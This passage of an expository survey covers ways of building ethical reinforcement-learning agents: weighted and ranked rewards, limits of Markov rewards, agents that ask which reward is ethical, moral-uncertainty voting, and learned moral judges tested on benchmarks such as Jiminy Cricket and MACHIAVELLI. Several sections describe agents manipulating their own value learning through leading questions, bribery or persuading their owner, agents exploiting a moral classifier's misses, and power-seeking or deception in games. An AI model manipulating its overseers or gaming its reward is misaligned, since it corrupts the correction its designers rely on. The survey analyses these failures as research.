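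The designer must also know the environment well enough to compute the convex hull, and the agent must train long enough to find an optimal policy. Above all, the designer must write the right ethical reward. The agent in the next section doesn't need this assumption because it asks questions instead. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, doubt that programmers can set such numbers by intuition. They ask why a medical delivery drone should lose 10 points for a minute's delay rather than 50, and note that published penalties for collisions by autonomous vehicles range from 10 to 1,000 points.

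They instead take the numbers from models that specialists already use. For a drone flying over a game reserve, for example, they compute the reward from a standard model of predator and prey populations, which estimates how much the drone disturbs the ecosystem. They report that such rewards were more consistent than hand-set ones and outperformed them in three simulated drone tasks. But the designer still has to make some ethical choices. For a drone delivering disaster aid, Rigley and colleagues multiply the predicted deaths, the number of people affected and the cost of the damage, assuming that all three are equally important.

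### Ranking several values

Most real tasks involve more than one moral value. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extend the method to several values, ranked from most to least important. They count the agent's own task as one of these values, "achievement". They tested the method on a simulated car with the values of safety, achievement and comfort, and the car's behaviour changed with their order.

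*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, an earlier workshop paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), specifies that achievement may never rank first. The ranking is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. Actions are compared on the highest-ranked value first, and on the next one only if they tie. The paper illustrates this with four actions and three unnamed values, which the table labels as if they belonged to the car.

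| Action | Safety | Achievement | Comfort | Total with weights 100, 10, 1 | Total with weights 4, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 5 | 4 | −46 | 15 |
| B | 8 | 1 | −2 | 808 | 33 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 3 | 843 | 47 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 3 | 253 | 26 |

Actions B and C tie on safety, so the ranking favours C, which scores higher on achievement. Both sets of weights also favour C. Suitable weights exist in any finite environment because policies that differ on safety always differ by at least some minimum amount, and the designer can weight safety heavily enough for that minimum to outweigh any possible gain on the lower values. The algorithm for finding the weights handled up to seven objectives and almost a million states in under five hours, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of values.

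A strict ranking also has a practical drawback. The slightest gain in safety outweighs any loss of achievement, so a car that is safest when parked would stay parked. To get it moving, the designer would have to treat small risks as zero.

### What one number per step cannot express

In all these versions, the agent ends up learning from one number per step. Vamplew and Foale (2021) argue that a single number is insufficient for some aspects of intelligence and, even where it works, carries an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a more precise limit on Markov rewards, which depend only on the present situation and not on how the agent got there. For some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward ranks those policies above the rest.

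Suppose a robot walks along two stretches of a shared path. It may keep left on both or right on both, but it must not switch sides, because people coming the other way rely on it to stay on one side. On the first stretch, the robot earns a reward of a for keeping left and b for keeping right, and on the second it earns c for left and d for right.

- Left on both earns a + c, and right on both earns b + d.
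- Left then right earns a + d, and right then left earns b + c.

The rewards for the two acceptable routes add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable routes therefore can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer chooses. The example is a variant of one by Abel and colleagues, in which the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each of two states.

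The designer could avoid this problem by rewarding only keeping left, which is enough if the robot needs some acceptable route and the left side is never blocked. Alternatively, the robot could remember which side it chose. Bowling and colleagues point out that the restriction applies to rewards defined on the same state space. If the state records the first choice, the robot can earn a point for matching it on the second stretch. Abel and colleagues also supply algorithms that construct a suitable reward if one exists and correctly report when none does.

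Another solution is to use several rewards. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. Two rewards are enough for the shared path. One gives 1 point for keeping left on the first stretch and −1 for keeping left on the second, and the other does the reverse. A route is acceptable if both totals are at least 0.

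| Route | One reward | The other | Sum with weights u and v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, right | 1 | −1 | u − v |
| Right, left | −1 | 1 | v − u |

The last column shows that the advantage disappears once the designer adds the rewards together. Whatever the weights, at least one unacceptable route scores as well as the acceptable ones. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that separate rewards may produce aligned behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single reward. The shared path supports this, but only for methods that keep the rewards separate throughout. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues combine their rewards so that the agent can use ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning.

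### Right and wrong do not come in degrees

Knoks and Slavkovik draw on metanormative theory, the study of concepts such as "right", "good" and "reason" across morality, self-interest and other domains. They explain that good and bad come in degrees and an act can be neither, whereas every act is either right or wrong, without degrees. A reward is a number, so it can represent how good an act is, or perhaps how strong a reason there is for it, but it can't represent the act as simply wrong. A penalty of 10 points for hitting the neighbour makes the act worse than a penalty of 5 would, and a large enough benefit can outweigh either.

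The best reply is that the policy, rather than the reward, determines whether an act is right or wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik themselves suggest calling an act right if it is part of an optimal policy, and an act is either part of one or not. If the ethical reward's weight is above the threshold, no available task reward can make it optimal to break a norm. But this definition makes any act outside an optimal policy wrong, including leaving rubbish where it harms nobody, which civility permits.

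Knoks and Slavkovik also object that one number can't represent several reasons. In their example, someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to rescue a drowning child. The promise still counts after the rescue, which helps explain why the rescuer feels a need to apologise. If the rescue earns an agent 100 points and breaking the promise loses 5, the agent receives 95, the same as for a slightly less valuable rescue with no promise involved, so it has no basis in the reward for an apology. The agent could also justify itself only by saying that it maximised the reward, which they consider uninformative.

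They credit Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues with making room for different kinds of moral reason. Separate rewards partly address the problem. The littering agent could report that always using the bin gains 1.2 points of civility over the regimented policy and loses 0.84 points on the task. It would need a separate table of values for each reward to do this, because a table learned from the combined reward holds only the sum.

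They mainly criticise the ranked version for ignoring context. A child's welfare matters more than a dinner promise when the child is drowning, but a serious promise may matter more than a grazed knee. If welfare always ranks first, the knee takes priority even over the serious promise. A defender could answer that rewards depend on the state, so the designer can give a grazed knee no welfare points when a serious promise is at stake. This works, much as adding memory works on the shared path, but in both cases the designer has to foresee the situation and settle it in advance.

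Knoks and Slavkovik also see achievement as a matter of the agent's self-interest rather than a moral value, and they would always rank it last. If it ranks any higher, they argue, the agent will sometimes learn to pursue its task at the expense of morality.

### Habits that outlast their rewards

Ghasemi and Crowley criticise both rules and rewards from the standpoint of virtue ethics, which puts a person's character first. They argue that rules written in advance tend to fail in ambiguous or changing situations and don't build lasting habits, and that single rewards hide the trade-offs between moral considerations and encourage agents to game the score. They treat a virtue as a stable disposition in the agent's policy, recommend virtue priors as one way to build ethical agents, and propose testing whether a virtue persists when incentives, partners or surroundings change.

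The littering agent would do badly on such a test. If the reward for reaching the goal rises from 20 to 200, the weight needed for ethical conduct rises from 0.7 to about 6.1, given the route lengths worked out above. If the agent goes on learning with the weight at 0.71, it will return to throwing rubbish at its neighbour. The designer could recalculate the weight, but only after noticing the change, and the agent's good conduct would still depend on the new calculation.

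Another example from Abel and colleagues, which Bowling and colleagues also describe, suggests a deeper problem. If two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, no Markov reward can rank one above the other. A robot that never meets an injured person earns the same return whether or not it would stop to help. That difference matters a great deal for virtue ethics, and it would also matter to anyone who later used the robot where it might meet an injured person.

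Ghasemi and Crowley would still use reward, but they recommend a separate reward for each virtue. They would then compare policies on the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one reward without doing worse on another. All three policies in the littering game are on this front. The comparison makes the trade-off visible, but someone still has to choose a policy, and Ghasemi and Crowley accept that this choice is underdetermined without a common scale for the rewards.

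Their proposals are an untested research agenda. They ask whether any such agent could ultimately avoid reducing its ethical guidance to a single reward, and suggest that if it can't, standard reinforcement learning itself may be at fault. The virtue prior has the same problem, because training still maximises a single score. If the task reward grows tenfold and the weight on the prior stays the same, the prior has a tenth of its former influence.

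## An agent that asks which reward is the ethical one

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given, so an agent using it can't discover that its ethical reward is wrong. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, propose an agent that is unsure which reward is the ethical one and can look for evidence. They assume that one true ethical reward exists and treat it as a hidden fact about the world, like the contents of a closed cupboard.

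### Planning around a hidden fact

They describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has the five parts of an ordinary Markov decision process, plus a set of possible observations and an observation function O(o | s′, a), which gives the probability of observing o when action a leads to state s′. Because the agent can't see the state, it keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. After each observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

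b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

T is the transition function, and the sum runs over the states s that the agent might have been in. States become more probable if they made the observation likely.

A policy now chooses actions using everything the agent has observed so far. Its value is its average return over the possible starting states, weighted by how likely the agent believes each one to be. An action that earns no reward can therefore be worth taking if the resulting observation improves later decisions. The observations could be answers to questions, demonstrations or feedback.

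### Cake or Death

Their first example comes from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), which based it on a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent can bake one cake or kill three people, and it considers each equally likely to be the ethical choice. Baking earns 1 point if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is ethical, and a wrong choice earns 0. The agent can also ask a companion which choice is ethical, and the companion always answers correctly.

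| Policy | If baking is ethical | If killing is ethical | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is ethical | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Asking is the best choice if it carries no penalty. If the agent can't ask, it kills, because it bakes only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that baking is ethical. It also kills without asking if the penalty for asking is more than half a point. Abel and colleagues don't discount future rewards, but if asking delays the reward by one step, a discount factor of γ reduces the value of asking to 2γ, and the agent kills without asking when γ is below 0.75.

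One claimed advantage of this agent is that it leaves a question unanswered when finding the answer would do too much harm. For example, it wouldn't perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical. But this protects people only if the agent already believes that the experiments are probably very bad.

The companion also has to be reliable. If the companion is right 70 per cent of the time, hearing "cake" raises the agent's belief that baking is ethical to 0.7. Baking is then worth 0.7 and killing 0.9, so the agent kills regardless of the companion's answer.

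In Abel and colleagues' second example, Burning Room, an owner sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route leads through any fire, which destroys the robot 70 per cent of the time. The long route spares the robot but gives the object a 5 per cent chance of burning. The robot doesn't know whether its owner cares more about the robot or the object, and it loses half a point for asking. Abel and colleagues conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask which one its owner cares about more.

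By the paper's figures, asking is the best choice only if the robot is between about 63 and 97 per cent sure that the owner prefers the object. The long route is worth 5.7, and the short one is worth 6.5 if the owner prefers the object and −11 if the owner prefers the robot. At even odds, asking is worth (5.7 + 6.5)/2 − 0.5 = 5.6, slightly less than taking the long route without asking. The figures are also inconsistent, since −11 is right only if the object burns along with the robot, and 6.5 only if the object survives.

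### Avoiding or steering the answer

Armstrong devised Cake or Death to show how an agent that learns its values might interfere with the learning. Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present, evenly divided values. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake, which it now values at 0.5. If it hears "death", it will kill, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 it expects from killing straight away, so it doesn't ask.

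A better design judges each possible future by the values the agent would hold in that future. This still fails if the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake" but keeps its divided values until it hears it. Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1, while killing without asking is worth 1.5. If the agent could make three cakes or cause one death, it would instead benefit from hearing "cake". Armstrong suggests that it could try to get that answer by asking leading questions, waiting until people were tired, or bribing them. *Proper value learning through indifference*, a forum post on the same problem, adds that an agent could choose the order in which it processes evidence.

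Armstrong proposes a requirement he calls "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the probability that the agent expects to assign to any candidate reward. If the agent is sure it will be told "cake", it must therefore already believe that baking is ethical.

Armstrong found that even this requirement is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and doesn't yet know which is which but will find out before it acts. If it expects to hear that the scarcer one is ethical, asking lowers its expected reward from 1.5 to 1, so it avoids the question, even though the odds between cake and death stay even throughout. The requirement therefore has to hold given any other fact the agent might learn, and he was unsure how to design an agent that met it.

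Abel and colleagues reply that a POMDP avoids the problem. The agent's objective never changes, only its belief about what the objective rewards, and the hidden fact determines the answer to its question. An agent that expects to hear "cake" therefore expects no reward from killing, so it bakes. The agent also gains nothing by asking a leading question. A question that always produced the answer "death" would carry no information, so the agent could expect a reward of only 1.5 after asking it, compared with 2 after a question whose answer depends on the hidden fact.

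This reply works if the agent cannot change the hidden fact. In Cake or Death, nothing the agent does affects whether killing is ethical. But in Burning Room, the hidden fact is the owner's preference, which a persuasive robot could alter. During a fire, the robot's best route is worth 6.5 if the owner prefers the object and 5.7 if the owner prefers the robot, so the robot would gain by persuading its owner to prefer the object. The designer would have to prevent this, perhaps by basing the reward on what the owner wanted before the conversation.

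Armstrong's remedy is to compensate the agent when its values change. If it expects 3 points under its old values and 1 under its new ones, it gets 2 extra points for switching, so it has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about. But Abel and colleagues point out that the agent then also has no motive to learn what is ethical.

### The numbers supplied before the question

The example is absurd, but it shows that the agent's choice depends heavily on its prior (the belief it starts with) and on the size of the rewards. If the prior chance that killing is ethical is lowered to 1 per cent, baking becomes the better choice when three lives are at stake. But if the agent could earn 1,000 points by killing 1,000 people, the same prior would make killing worth 10 points and baking 0.99. A 100-point penalty for wrongful killing would help. Killing three people would then be worth −48.5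 points at even odds that killing is ethical, so the agent would bake even if it couldn't ask.

Asking questions also can't lead the agent to the right reward if its list of candidates leaves that reward out. Abel and colleagues call modelling the possible ethical rewards a critical part of their approach. They leave open who should teach the agent and what it should do when its teachers disagree. One person could take responsibility for the agent, or the agent could try to satisfy some combination of everyone's preferences.

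POMDPs are also hard to solve. No algorithm can find the optimal policy for every POMDP that has no time limit, and even with a limit the problem is intractable in general. In their review of the field, Vishwanath and colleagues list only two papers that use POMDPs.

Knoks and Slavkovik say the proposal has a distinct moral reward, which they found missing from the Pac-Man system. But they consider the learned policy moral only incidentally, because the agent adopts it to maximise expected reward, and other policies are also morally optimal. For example, if baking is ethical, an agent that bakes at once does just as well as one that asks first.

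This objection seems too harsh when asking carries no penalty. The agent is maximising the ethical reward, and asking is the only one of the three policies that earns the highest possible reward in both cases. An agent that bakes without asking is right only by luck. The objection is stronger when asking reduces the reward by more than half a point, because the agent then maximises expected reward by killing three people, despite a 50% chance that killing them is wrong.

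### Treating a written reward as evidence

A reward function gives the agent some evidence about the true reward, which is what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how to infer the true reward from the reward function and the setting it was written for, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour.

In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that drives to a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, but the robot later encounters lava. If it takes her reward literally, it may drive straight through. A reward with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the setting she considered, so her choice of reward is no evidence of whether she minds lava.

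To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how much of each terrain the robot crosses. They also assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training setting:

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ)

Here w lists the true weights, φ lists the average features the robot collects when it follows the written reward in training, and β is how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w. Since no training route crosses lava, the lava entry in φ is 0, and the written reward fits every possible lava weight equally well.

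Being unsure how much weight to give lava isn't enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose each step loses 1 point. The short route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while the long route takes eight steps around it. The robot considers three possible weights for lava equally likely.

| Route | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight −10 | Lava weight +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
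| Through the lava | −4 | −14 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Around it | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average of the plausible rewards takes the short route, just as it would if it took Alice's reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of those rewards.

In a simulation of this approach, the training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, which the training map lacked. The robot that inferred the designer's aim entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. In another test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot that inferred the aim went to the target that both sensors recognised.

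Both tests gave the robot features that could distinguish lava. A more realistic version gave it only 50 numbers describing each square, with no indicator for lava. It still avoided lava when the written reward was based directly on those numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. All the designers were simulated, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave experiments with people to future work.

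The method addresses generalisation failures but doesn't repair a reward that was wrong from the start. If a designer rewards speed in a pharmacy where the robot can steal, the method treats the resulting theft as evidence that the designer doesn't mind theft.

Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The same caution could matter ethically. If a customer collapses, both approaching and walking past might be terrible under some plausible reward, so a cautious robot might keep its distance when it ought to help.

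They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important, and doing so would make the method more like Abel and colleagues' agent. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a system that asks the user about the states where it is most uncertain. The rewards the robot considers possible must still include one close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the true reward to come from a different set than the rewards a designer can write, but it still needs a prior over that set.

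### Letting moral theories vote

An agent may be uncertain about morality itself rather than about what a particular designer wants. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give an agent several moral theories. Each theory has its own reward function and a credence, the probability that the theory is right. The designer sets the credences, which add up to 1.

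The obvious method is to multiply each theory's reward by the agent's credence in that theory and add the results. This works only if the theories measure reward on the same scale. Cake or Death assumes they do by counting one death under one theory as equal to one cake under the other. If the cake theory's reward were 10 instead of 1, baking would be worth 5 and killing would still be worth 1.5, so an agent that couldn't ask would bake instead of killing.

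Ecoffet and Lehman explore this using versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. In one version, the agent can do nothing, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or stop it by pushing a large man in front of it. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. The deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm the agent causes and objects most strongly to pushing. Suppose five people are on the main track and each theory has a credence of 0.5.

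| Action | Utilitarian | Deontological | Weighted sum | Weighted sum, deontological rewards × 10 | Variance vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −2.5 | −20.5 | −0.20 |
| Switch tracks | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −6 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.20 |

Multiplying all the deontological rewards by 10 doesn't change that theory's preferences, but it changes the action with the best weighted sum from switching tracks to doing nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in a simpler trolley problem when they raised the deontological penalty for switching from 1 to 10. They argue that neither scale is more correct because harm and causal responsibility have no common unit.

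They therefore want each theory's influence to depend on its credence, not its scale. Under their first method, Nash voting, every theory gets the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and the program weights the votes by credence. The program learns how each theory should vote by having the theories compete with one another. When there was only one decision to make, both theories used all their votes on it, so the one with the higher credence won no matter how many people were in danger. Nash voting also almost never switched tracks in the three-way problem, although switching is the natural compromise.

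Ecoffet and Lehman avoid these faults with variance voting, a method from moral philosophy that they extended to sequences of decisions. The score for action a in state s is

Σ Cᵢ [Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)] / σᵢ

where Cᵢ is the credence of theory i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the theory expects from the action, and μᵢ(s) is its average over the available actions. Dividing by σᵢ, which measures how widely the theory's values typically spread around that average, cancels any change of scale. The last column of the table applies the formula to this one decision, whereas the trained agent averages the spread over all the states it encounters. Switching tracks wins, and it would still win if the deontological rewards were multiplied by 10.

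Variance voting has a weakness: adding an option that no theory favours can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the simpler trolley problem, worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the deontological one. Neither theory ever favoured it, but in many cases the agent stopped switching tracks and did nothing. The doomsday action widens the spread of utilitarian values so much that, after normalisation, the difference between one victim and five becomes very small. If five people are in danger and σᵢ is calculated from this decision alone, the utilitarian credence needed for switching rises from 50 to about 89 per cent.

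Nash voting avoided this problem. But a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that every deterministic voting method has at least one of three defects: one theory always determines the result, the method sometimes chooses an action that every theory ranks below the same alternative, or an irrelevant option can change the result. The experiments illustrate these trade-offs in small grid worlds, with one training run per variant, and can't show which defect would matter least in other settings.

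Killing has an advantage in Cake or Death because it is worth 3 points instead of 1, and variance voting would remove that advantage. If baking and killing were the only available actions, each theory would give its preferred action a score of 1 and the other −1, and these scores would then be weighted by credence. Equal credences would produce a tie, and an agent with 51 per cent credence in the killing theory would kill. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking credences from the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people affected, and leave it to future research whether an agent could revise them from experience.

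## Game-playing agents rewarded by a learned moral judge

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote a reward for each moral theory by hand, which is feasible for a trolley problem with three actions. A text adventure may accept thousands of commands, too many for anyone to score morally in advance. Several research groups have instead trained a classifier on examples of good and bad conduct and used it to score the agent's actions. The classifier can rate acts in settings that its examples don't describe, whereas Quixote could reward only the events in its stories.

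### A comic strip with built-in labels

In *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always misbehaves in the same everyday situation, so every sentence about them comes with a moral label. *Learning Norms from Stories* used strips from 1995 to 2017, because social conventions had changed since the comic began, and replaced the names with pronouns so that a program couldn't rely on them to choose a label. This gave 1,387 sentences, half for training and half for testing. A program had to label each one "normative" (in line with what society expects) or "non-normative".

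BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of general text, performed best. After further training on the comics, it labelled 90.8 per cent of the test sentences correctly. Twenty people who tried the same task matched the comics only 81.8 per cent of the time, so BERT had probably learned some of the magazine's own conventions as well as widely shared manners.

To guide an agent, the classifier must also work on other texts. The researchers tried it on *Plotto*, a 1928 book of stock plot events, and on plot summaries of science fiction. Five people labelled each event, and the researchers kept only the events that nearly all of them labelled the same way.

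| Accuracy (%) | Comics | Plotto | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the comics | 90.8 | 74.1 | 65.0 |
| XLNet (a similar model), trained on the comics | 84.6 | 54.3 | 73.1 |
| BERT, trained on the comics and then on the new text | – | 83.8 | 87.4 |
| Always giving the more common label | about 51 | about 74 | about 63 |

The last row follows from the precision and recall figures in the paper. On *Plotto*, BERT was no more accurate than a program that gives the same answer every time, though it found about half of the events with the rarer label. The models therefore learned only a little about other kinds of story from the comics alone. Labelled examples from the new text helped much more, but someone has to collect them for each new setting.

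### From classifier to reward

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used the comics classifier to train agents in three small text games. They report that the classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar texts was 83 and 85 per cent, which is closer to the results after extra training than to those before it.

In Playground World, the agent can help or annoy its teammates as it prepares for a match. In Superhero World, it has to stop a bank robbery, which takes fewer steps if it beats an informant and shoots the robbers than if it asks questions and persuades them to surrender. In Clerk World, it stamps forms at a post office, and each time it helps a customer, it loses the chance to earn points for one form.

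A bare command such as "eat carrot" gives the classifier little to work with, so crowd workers wrote longer descriptions, three for each action. Whenever the agent acts, the program picks one of the three at random and passes it to the classifier. The classifier returns two numbers, L₊ for its confidence that the act is normative and L₋ for its confidence that it is not. Al Nahian and colleagues tried three ways of using them:

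- multiply the game's reward by L₊
- multiply the game's reward by L₊ − L₋
- leave the reward alone, and multiply the agent's own preference score for each available action by L₊ − L₋ before it chooses

The third method is called policy shaping, because it alters the agent's choices directly.

In Superhero World, an agent trained on the game's points alone learned the violent route, while the two agents with altered rewards almost always took the peaceful one. But in Clerk World, those two agents hardly ever helped anyone. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the moral reward was too small to make up for the lost points. By their formulas, though, it was zero, because they multiply the moral rating by the game's points, and helping a customer earns no points.

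The agent with policy shaping behaved normatively two to six times as often, but its game score was only about 40 per cent of the best observed. Its formula can also make bad acts more likely, because preference scores can be negative. An action that the agent scores at −2 and the classifier at −1 ends up with a score of 2.

### Jiminy Cricket: a conscience for adventure games

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues moved from miniature games to 25 full-length text adventures by the 1980s games company Infocom. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every event that mattered morally. Each mark records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft is a 2, and lying or trespassing is a 1. An agent's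 "immorality" is the total severity of its bad acts towards others in one round of play, so three lies count as much as one killing. Hendrycks and colleagues note that users can choose other weights.

These marks serve only to test agents. The "artificial conscience" that steers them is a separate language model, RoBERTa, trained on short everyday scenarios with moral labels. It works alongside an agent that uses one language model, GPT-2, to suggest commands and Q-learning to choose among them. Before each choice, the conscience changes the value of a command a in context c:

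Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10 if f(a) > 0.39, and Q(c, a) otherwise

Here f(a) is the conscience's estimate of how immoral the command is. A deduction of 10 effectively bans a command. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold so that the conscience would wrongly flag about 10 per cent of harmless commands. They compared this ban with a penalty of half a point for each act judged immoral, and tested both with perfect information from the students' marks.

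| Agent | Immorality | Share of game completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Penalty, learned conscience | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Ban, learned conscience | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Penalty, students' marks | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Ban, students' marks | 0.13 | 3.52 |
| Walkthrough by a human expert | 14.12 | 100 |

The learned conscience reduced immorality by 39 per cent with almost no loss of score. The paper's text gives 64 per cent and an improvement in 23 of the 25 games, but its tables give 39 per cent and 22 games. The gap between 1.90 and 0.13 shows how much harm resulted from the conscience's mistakes. The conscience rates only the command, not the scene, so "take the lamp" gets the same rating whoever owns the lamp.

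Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a conscience can improve behaviour without reducing performance. Their result is weak evidence about competent agents, because the agents they tested completed less than 4 per cent of a game on average and had little score to lose. In the expert walkthroughs, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral, so an agent that played well would have to choose between points and good conduct much more often.

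### MACHIAVELLI: the price in points

In 2023, Pan and colleagues created a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI to test that conflict. It contains 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player picks actions from a menu. Its labels cover ethical violations (such as deception, killing and stealing), losses of well-being for other characters, and power-seeking, which includes gaining money and social influence. According to *AI Deception* (2023), a survey that summarises the original results, agents trained on reward without ethical guardrails were the best at achieving their goals but behaved the least ethically. GPT-4 also faced a sharp trade-off between achieving goals and behaving ethically.

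Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, later repeated the comparison on ten of the games. They reported points as a percentage of those available, and scaled violations and power-seeking so that a random agent scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points alone | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained on points with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
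| Trained on points, then steered at half strength | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Trained on points, then steered at full strength | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Llama 2, a language model | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| Llama 2, told to behave ethically | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

The artificial conscience works much as it does in Jiminy Cricket, by lowering the value of suspect actions during training. The steered agents use the new method that Mujtaba and colleagues propose, which leaves the trained agent unchanged and adjusts its choices as it plays:

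π(a) = (1 − α)P_RL(a) + αP_attribute(a)

P_RL is the probability that the trained agent would take action a. P_attribute comes from classifiers trained on other games to detect a particular wrong, such as killing. The strength α runs from 0 to 1. The steered rows in the table are averages over agents, each steered away from a single wrong or form of power-seeking.

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering produces more ethical behaviour than a conscience applied in training. The conscience removed about nine-tenths of the violations above the random level and lowered the score by 7 per cent. Steering at half strength removed only slightly more violations but lowered the score by 47 per cent. At full strength, the classifier determines every choice and the agent scores no better than chance.

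Steering's main advantages are that it needs no retraining and can target a specific wrong. An agent steered at full strength away from killing killed half as often as a random one. But agents that avoided killing tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the alternative to killing in these games is often a milder wrong. Mujtaba and colleagues also steered conscience-trained agents towards harm, and deception and killing rose almost to the level of agents trained on points alone.

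The Llama 2 results are weak evidence about current language models. Mujtaba and colleagues used the small 7-billion-parameter version of the 2023 model, and it scored barely more points than a random agent.

### MoralityGym: exact labels and ranked norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, contains 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. The designers rank the norms, and the program, rather than a learned judge, reports exactly when an agent breaks one. An agent's score is a weighted average of how well it follows each norm, with weights so unequal that a higher norm nearly always outweighs all those below it.

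In one example, an agent can let a trolley kill five people, divert it towards three others, or push one person in front of it. If the norm against pushing ranks above the norm against deaths, their weights are 200 and 1 respectively.

| Action | Deaths | Respect for "don't push" | Respect for "minimise deaths" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Switch tracks | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.997 |
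| Push | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.004 |

Two additional deaths change the score by 0.002, so a near-perfect score can hide a serious failure on a lower norm.

Rosen and colleagues trained one agent on the task reward alone, which is given for reaching a goal quickly. On the standard switch problem, it scored 0.037, well below a random agent's 0.297. Subtracting a penalty for broken norms from the reward raised the score to 0.935. Of two algorithms designed to keep such penalties below a limit, one scored 0.890 and the other only 0.024.

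The most striking comparison comes from a task that allows self-sacrifice, where the agent with the moral cost scored 0.996 and the agent without it scored 0.192. A random agent scored 0.955, so the moral cost mostly undid damage that the task reward had caused. The cost used in training also comes from the same norms as the test score. These results show what an agent can do with a correct moral signal, which a learned judge doesn't provide.

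### Why a good judge can be a bad target

A moral classifier's accuracy is an average over sentences that the game-playing agent didn't choose. Once the classifier is part of the reward, the agent's behaviour determines which acts the classifier rates, and training favours the acts with the highest reward.

Suppose a game offers 20 harmful shortcuts, and a judge has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing each one. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The agent will tend to learn that shortcut during training, because it brings extra points without a penalty. A judge that catches nine in ten harmful acts may therefore do little to prevent harm, since the agent can exploit a single miss.

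The comics classifier made many mistakes that an agent could find. The table shows some of the average ratings Al Nahian and colleagues report for their games.

| Act | Confidence that it is normative | Confidence that it is not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | +0.163 |
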